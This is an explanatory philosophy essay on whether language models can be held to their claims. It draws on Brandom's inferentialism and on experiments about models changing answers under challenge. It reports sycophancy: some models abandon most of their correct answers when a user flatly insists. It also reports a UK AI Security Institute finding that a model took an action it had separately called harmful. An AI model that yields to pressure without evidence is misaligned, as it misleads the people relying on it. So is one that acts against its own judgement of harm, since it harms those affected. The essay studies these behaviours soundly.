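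Other philosophers use Brandom's own theory to include AI systems in the space of reasons. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that any system able to exchange reasons belongs there, however complicated its network is. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, find that Brandom's view of meaning suits the design of language models better than theories that define a word's meaning as what it represents. Sambrotta cites Simonelli's "Sapience without sentience" (2026) for the proposal that a system could have conceptual understanding without the conscious awareness that animals have.

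Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"* summarises a position in between, held by the philosopher Pete Wolfendale. Wolfendale accepts that current models have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world, and compares their output to rumours. A rumour may have no single author who means it, yet people understand it, question it and trace where it came from. The comparison works well for a claim that someone copies from a chatbot and passes on, but less well during the conversation, because the user can ask the model to explain what it said, which is impossible with a rumour.

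### From statistical training to norms

Sambrotta's argument against the models goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train a model to predict the next token, and then to write answers that people rate highly.
2. So the model has learned only which tokens tend to follow which.
3. Knowing this is different from grasping what a claim implies and what it rules out.
4. So norms of inference do not bind the model.

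Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call inferences like the one from 1 to 2 the "redescription fallacy". The goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Evolution selected our ancestors only for reproductive success, yet humans can do algebra. Gomes and Shyam (2024) similarly argue that the slogan "it only predicts the next token" does not imply a fundamental limit on a model's cognition.

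There is evidence that models learn more than which words go together. Millière and Buckner describe models that were trained only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject, but still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, uses as a case study an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A separate classifier could then read from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%.

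Sambrotta could accept all this and reply that the Othello model merely conforms to the rules of Othello in a more complicated way, whereas a human player who makes an illegal move treats it as a mistake when someone points it out. This argument is better than the one from statistics, but it makes the question depend on how a system responds to correction, which researchers can test.

Sambrotta doubts that any such test could be enough, because behaviour alone never shows that a speaker has the normative standing to assert things. But it is hard to say what people have beyond their behaviour. Marchettoni (2014) argues in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms* that Brandom himself fails to distinguish norms from regularities of behaviour, because everything he says about people treating each other as committed could be restated in terms of what they are disposed to do. If that is right,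 it is unclear whether people meet the standard that was supposed to exclude language models. A follower of Brandom can answer that norms are basic and that people acquire their standing from a community that holds them to account. But then a model's standing would depend on how people treat it and how it responds, and its statistical training would not settle the matter.

### One answer about AI companions

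Muhammad looked at how a model responds. In November 2025 Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and read its short answer as a set of commitments:

- Adults should in general be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
- AI companions can give real comfort to isolated or anxious people.
- They also carry risks, including dependency, social withdrawal, exploitation of emotional attachment and loss of privacy.
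- A ban would therefore be disproportionate, and governments should regulate instead, for example with age limits.

Muhammad then asked the model to reconsider its position in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It agreed that dependency can damage people's ability to form real relationships, that targeting exploits loneliness, and that it is troubling for companies to profit from vulnerable users. It still opposed a ban, because governments regulate social media, gaming and dating apps without banning them.

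Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate lonely users, those users are not choosing freely, as the first commitment assumed, and that the model never revised that commitment. The comparison with social media also doesn't explain why regulation is enough when a company deliberately exploits people. These are real gaps in the argument, but harsher words are not new evidence. Reversing its policy because someone used them would make a model easier to manipulate without making it more responsible.

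In the next challenge, Muhammad supplied hypothetical evidence, telling the model to suppose that long-term studies show AI companions making users more withdrawn and their mental health worse. The model conceded that this would contradict the benefits it had claimed, weaken the premise that adults were making informed choices, and make prohibition "more defensible", as it is for certain drugs and unsafe medical devices. But it never wrote that its claim about comfort had been false, and it did not endorse a ban. It kept to phrases such as "if the data showed", and asked whether better design could reduce the harm or a ban would create a black market. Muhammad concludes that the model described what revising its position would involve but did not revise it.

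This may be too harsh. If a loan applicant asks a clerk to suppose that her debts were half as large, the clerk can answer that the bank would then probably lend to her, and this withdraws nothing the clerk said earlier. It would be different if she produced new evidence, such as a payslip. The claim about comfort is also compatible with the imagined studies, since whisky both comforts and harms people. Muhammad replies that the model was too cautious to make any definite claim that it could be held to. That would be a serious fault if it happened regularly, but a single conversation cannot show that it does. Muhammad did not repeat the test or give it to people, and admits that many would have hedged in the same way.

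Muhammad answers the comparison with people by saying that someone can remind a person next month of what she said, and any revision she makes binds her from then on. With Claude, readers supply most of the continuity. This is a strong point, but it doesn't depend on the transcript, because it would be just as strong if Claude had withdrawn its claim perfectly.

### How often models give up right and wrong answers

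Larger experiments can at least show whether models change their answers for good reasons. A model that treats arguments as reasons should give up a wrong answer when given a good argument against it and keep a right answer when given a bad one. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines separate measures for yielding to pressure that comes with no new information and for correcting a mistake after seeing relevant evidence. Counting changed answers would mix up the two. *FIGS* (2026) describes 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence partway through. A standard test for **sycophancy**, the tendency to agree with the user, recorded a change of sides in 25 of them, but a second assessment found nothing wrong with 14 of those changes.

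Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured both kinds of change in eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and found cases in which two models disagreed. They then challenged one model with the other's answer, sometimes adding all or half of the other's reasoning. In about half the cases the first model had been right, so it should have kept its answer. The table shows how often, on average, models adopted the challenger's answer:

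| Challenge | When the model had been right | When the model had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Answer only, neutrally worded | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones under every kind of challenge. They also responded to some extent to the quality of the reasoning. When another model marked a sample of the arguments out of 25, successful challenges scored on average 0.89 points higher than the reasoning they challenged, while failed challenges scored 2.58 points lower.

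The result in the last row is much worse. A flat statement with no argument swayed the models more than a full argument did, and they abandoned three quarters of their right answers. A model might reasonably take "The answer should be C" as a correction from someone who knows, since other people's word is often good evidence. But this would not explain another of Kim and Khashabi's results, that most models were more likely to accept a wrong argument when it came as a user's objection than when they were shown the same two arguments side by side and asked which was more accurate. In the side-by-side comparison, Llama 3.3 70B chose the wrong argument over its own right one in 43.4% of cases, compared with 80.3% when the argument came as an objection. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 13.4% and 23.5%. One model, GPT-4o mini, did the opposite.

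The figures for wrong answers might also be higher because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, and so give way more easily without assessing the challenge. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) suggests this explanation for a similar pattern, and reports that writing out a chain of thought protected right answers more than wrong ones.

These models are old now, but some later ones did no better. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed models an argument for a wrong answer after they had answered a question correctly, without saying that a user disagreed. Seven models changed their correct answers at rates ranging from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B and 23.4% for GPT-5.1 to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning. They also tested only correct answers, so a model that never changed an answer would have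 had a perfect score.

Room to think seems to matter a lot. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after every answer, right or wrong, and varied how much they could write before answering again. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. The change in overall accuracy is

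$$\Delta = (1 - a)\,c - a\,k$$

where *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons. Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first. It therefore gained 0.34 × 43.2, or 14.7 percentage points, and lost 0.66 × 13.6, or 9.0, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The challenge helps whenever *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), which is 76% here.

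The challenge contained no argument, so Qwen3-4B's reason for correcting itself must have come from its own second attempt. This looks more like reconsidering than giving in. With short replies, however, reconsidering and giving in were hard to tell apart. When Lee changed Qwen3-4B's activations to stop it from abandoning right answers, the model also stopped correcting nearly all its wrong ones. It had apparently become stubborn, so it was no better than a compliant model at treating objections as reasons.

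Lee also found that a concession in a transcript doesn't always mean the model has changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it kept about four fifths of its correct answers. Muhammad's model conceded points without withdrawing the claims they undermined, whereas OLMo-2 often admitted a mistake it hadn't made and then gave the same answer again.

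A change of answer is also a crude measure, because reasons vary in weight. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) describes a finer test, in which a model estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When the researchers added evidence of improvement, the estimate fell on average by 11.7 percentage points for subtle evidence, 18.7 for moderate and 25.6 for strong. Neutral or repeated evidence hardly changed it. Someone who treated the evidence as a reason would respond in this way, although the model reacted more strongly to bad news than to good.

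How much a model changes its forecast is a poor guide to whether it had good reasons to change it. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), 16 pieces of evidence on average multiplied the odds that Qwen3 gave to the true outcome by about 2.7, and the odds that Claude Opus 5 gave by about 1.4. Qwen3 was the most responsive of the models, but its forecasts were the least accurate.

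The clinical result is probably the best sign here that a model treats something as a reason, but a simple formula could also lower its estimate when a patient's breathing improves. Unlike a formula, a language model can also respond if a nurse says that the readings belong to the patient in the next bed. But the experiments by Kim and Khashabi suggest that some models would respond almost as readily if the nurse were wrong. A useful test would separately vary whether the nurse is right and how strongly the nurse insists. *BeliefScope* (2026) similarly objects that existing tests cannot separate the effects of evidence and pressure when a user supplies both.

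### Judging an action harmful and doing it anyway

All these tests compare statements with other statements, but what people say also commits them to act in certain ways. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. If she shows no sign of wanting to leave, she probably doesn't understand what she said.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model could describe an action as harmful and still take it. The researchers asked for its judgement separately from the test in which it acted. The model could therefore produce the relevant consideration when asked, but that consideration did not reliably stop it from acting.

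People also do things that they sincerely believe are wrong, so the finding does not show that the model's judgement was meaningless. But a person who does this usually has to deal with both the judgement and the act. A colleague can ask how she reconciles them, and she may feel ashamed or make an excuse. The model gave its opinion in one conversation and acted in another, and unless someone copies text between them, neither contains anything that conflicts with the other. Asking a bank's model whether marking people down for their postcodes is wrong is therefore a poor way to find out whether the model does it.

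### What could bind a model to its word

To hold a model to its claims, people need a record of them. The text of a conversation can serve as that record, but it doesn't by itself commit the model to what it said. A clerk who finds her signature on an old letter recognises that she has to deal with it, and she can often remember why she signed.

Nikeghbal and colleagues tested something close to this. In some trials they told the model that it had produced the argument for the wrong answer itself, in an earlier session. All seven models then gave up right answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. So the models gave extra weight to a claim because it was supposedly theirs, and this made them less accurate. What they were told was also misleading, because the researchers had instructed the model to argue for the wrong answer. A person might have objected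 that they only wrote the argument because they were asked to, but the models had no memory of the session and could not check.

Developers might instead tell a model to stand by what it says. Lee tried this by instructing Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. When replies were short, the instruction made no measurable difference to how often the model abandoned right answers or corrected wrong ones.

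It is also unclear who or what the commitment would bind. The same trained network can run thousands of conversations at once and may take different sides in them. If the bank switches to a newer version, the new model will have the old one's name but different settings. Companies solve a similar problem by legal convention: the law treats a firm as a single party, so it remains bound by contracts that its former employees signed. People could adopt a similar convention for models, so that each model inherited its predecessor's claims. The convention would work badly if the model's answers varied too much from one conversation to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models' outputs are stable enough to be explained as the pursuit of goals, and find the evidence inconclusive.

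Speakers can also face sanctions for what they say. A clerk who keeps making false statements will lose her colleagues' trust and perhaps her job, and knowing this gives her a reason to be careful. Users can stop trusting a model too, and on Brandom's account that is already a penalty, because they no longer treat the model as entitled to its claims. Developers can also retrain it. But retraining may improve a model in the way that a technician improves a faulty set of scales, without the prospect of retraining ever having given the model a reason to be careful. Those who think that only something capable of remorse can be responsible will not count this as holding the model to account, though others may care more about whether it gets the next case right.

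### Who answers instead

The loan applicant can ask the bank to answer for the letter even if philosophers haven't settled this question. Sambrotta objected to treating a chatbot as a spokesman because nobody identifiable stands behind it, but a bank that sends out a model's letters under its own name is identifiable. The clerk in the earlier example had to answer for the letter because she signed it, even though she took no part in the decision. The bank can take responsibility for a model's letter in the same way. Muhammad recommends something similar, with institutions using models' explanations to support their decisions while people remain accountable for them.

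Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash has no institution, such as a bank, to complain to about the answer. The developer chose how to train the model but has never seen this answer, and the user may be unable to judge it. If she repeats it to a friend, she is making the claim herself, much as the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* had to answer to the court for cases that ChatGPT had invented. Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that debates about whether a model's words refer to real things do not address this kind of problem, since a model can refer to real things and still make false claims about them. Poibeau wants more attention to assertion, commitment and accountability.

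Taking responsibility for an explanation is also harder than signing it. Suppose the model writes that it refused the applicant because of her debts, and the bank adopts this as its own explanation. If she disputes the size of her debts, a member of staff can check the figure, but if she asks whether the debts caused the refusal, nobody at the bank can answer from memory, and the model's account is unreliable. The staff could run her file through the model again several times with smaller debts, and then with her actual debts and a different postcode. Doing this before they send the letter would give them some grounds for the explanation they sign.
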